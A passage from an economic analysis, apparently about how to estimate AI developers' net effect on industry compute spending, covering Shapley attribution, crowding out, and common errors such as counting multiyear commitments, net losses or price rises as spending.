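This mistake is easy to make with OpenAI's July increase of $150 billion. OpenAI may have raised its plan only because it saw both Claude Code's sales and the growth of its own Codex, and would not have responded to either one alone. In that case, Anthropic and Codex each have a separate effect of the full $150 billion, which makes Anthropic's r about 0.32. The Shapley value assigns $75 billion to each, which lowers Anthropic's r to 0.16.

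The larger figure measures the net effect as defined here, because removing Anthropic would have removed the whole increase. The Shapley value is better for dividing responsibility among several causes, but it can mislead someone making a decision. The second founder's Shapley value is only $5 billion, but if the first founder has already resigned and rented an office, the second founder's choice determines the full $10 billion.

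Shapley values also depend on how one groups the participants. If Anthropic and Amazon were both necessary, each gets half the effect. If one counts Anthropic's seven founders separately and treats each as necessary, Amazon's share drops to an eighth.

Crowding out makes the sum of developers' separate effects too small. If each of five developers raised the total by 75 cents per dollar it spent, their separate effects would add up to three-quarters of their combined spending, because if any one of them disappeared, the others would spend an extra 25 cents for each dollar it had spent.

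### Other common errors

Treating Anthropic's multiyear commitments as a single year's spending overstates its annual effect on industry spending. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports more than $895 billion of expected spending. Multiplying that by the central case's 0.75 gives a net effect of $671 billion, nearly as much as all hyperscaler capex for 2026. But only about $448 billion of the commitments falls before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Some of the committed money may never be spent, because Anthropic's contracts with customers are mostly shorter than its contracts for compute, and the company warns that the revenue it is counting on may not arrive.

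**Losses treated as spending.** Rubio-Licht also reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter and attributes it largely to computing costs. That can't be right, because the loss was larger than the company's entire operating expenses. The compute bill was $9.9 billion, and the operating loss was only $567 million. Most of the net loss must come from items outside the running of the business, probably changes in the value of securities such as convertible notes. Those changes are not spending on chips.

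Cash burn can mislead in the other direction. Stan reports that OpenAI's projected burn to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its July plan for compute and infrastructure was well above its February figure. Partners pay for much of the construction, so a smaller burn doesn't mean less building.

**Price rises treated as compute.** When prices rise, spending on compute grows faster than the amount of compute used. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue rose by 46%. Dina reports that revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72. If the $5 billion of short-term compute would have cost a third less under long-term contracts, and Anthropic bought little short-term compute in the second quarter, the bill at long-term prices would have grown by about 47%, almost the same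 as revenue. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity, so its bill could later grow more slowly than its use of chips.

Chip supply provides a check against treating reallocation as growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Anthropic's bill has grown fourfold a year, but it would have grown 2.5-fold if the company had only kept pace with supply at constant prices. Half of the increase therefore came from taking a larger share of the world's chips or paying more for them. Not all of the growth was taken from rivals, though, because You and Bye found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

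Differences in accounting can also make a customer's move between companies look like growth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud company sells access to Claude, but before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the compute behind similar sales. Suppose that in 2025 a customer who needed $100 million of compute switched from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud to Claude on Amazon's. Anthropic's compute bill would have risen by $100 million and OpenAI's wouldn't have fallen, even if the industry used as many chips as before.
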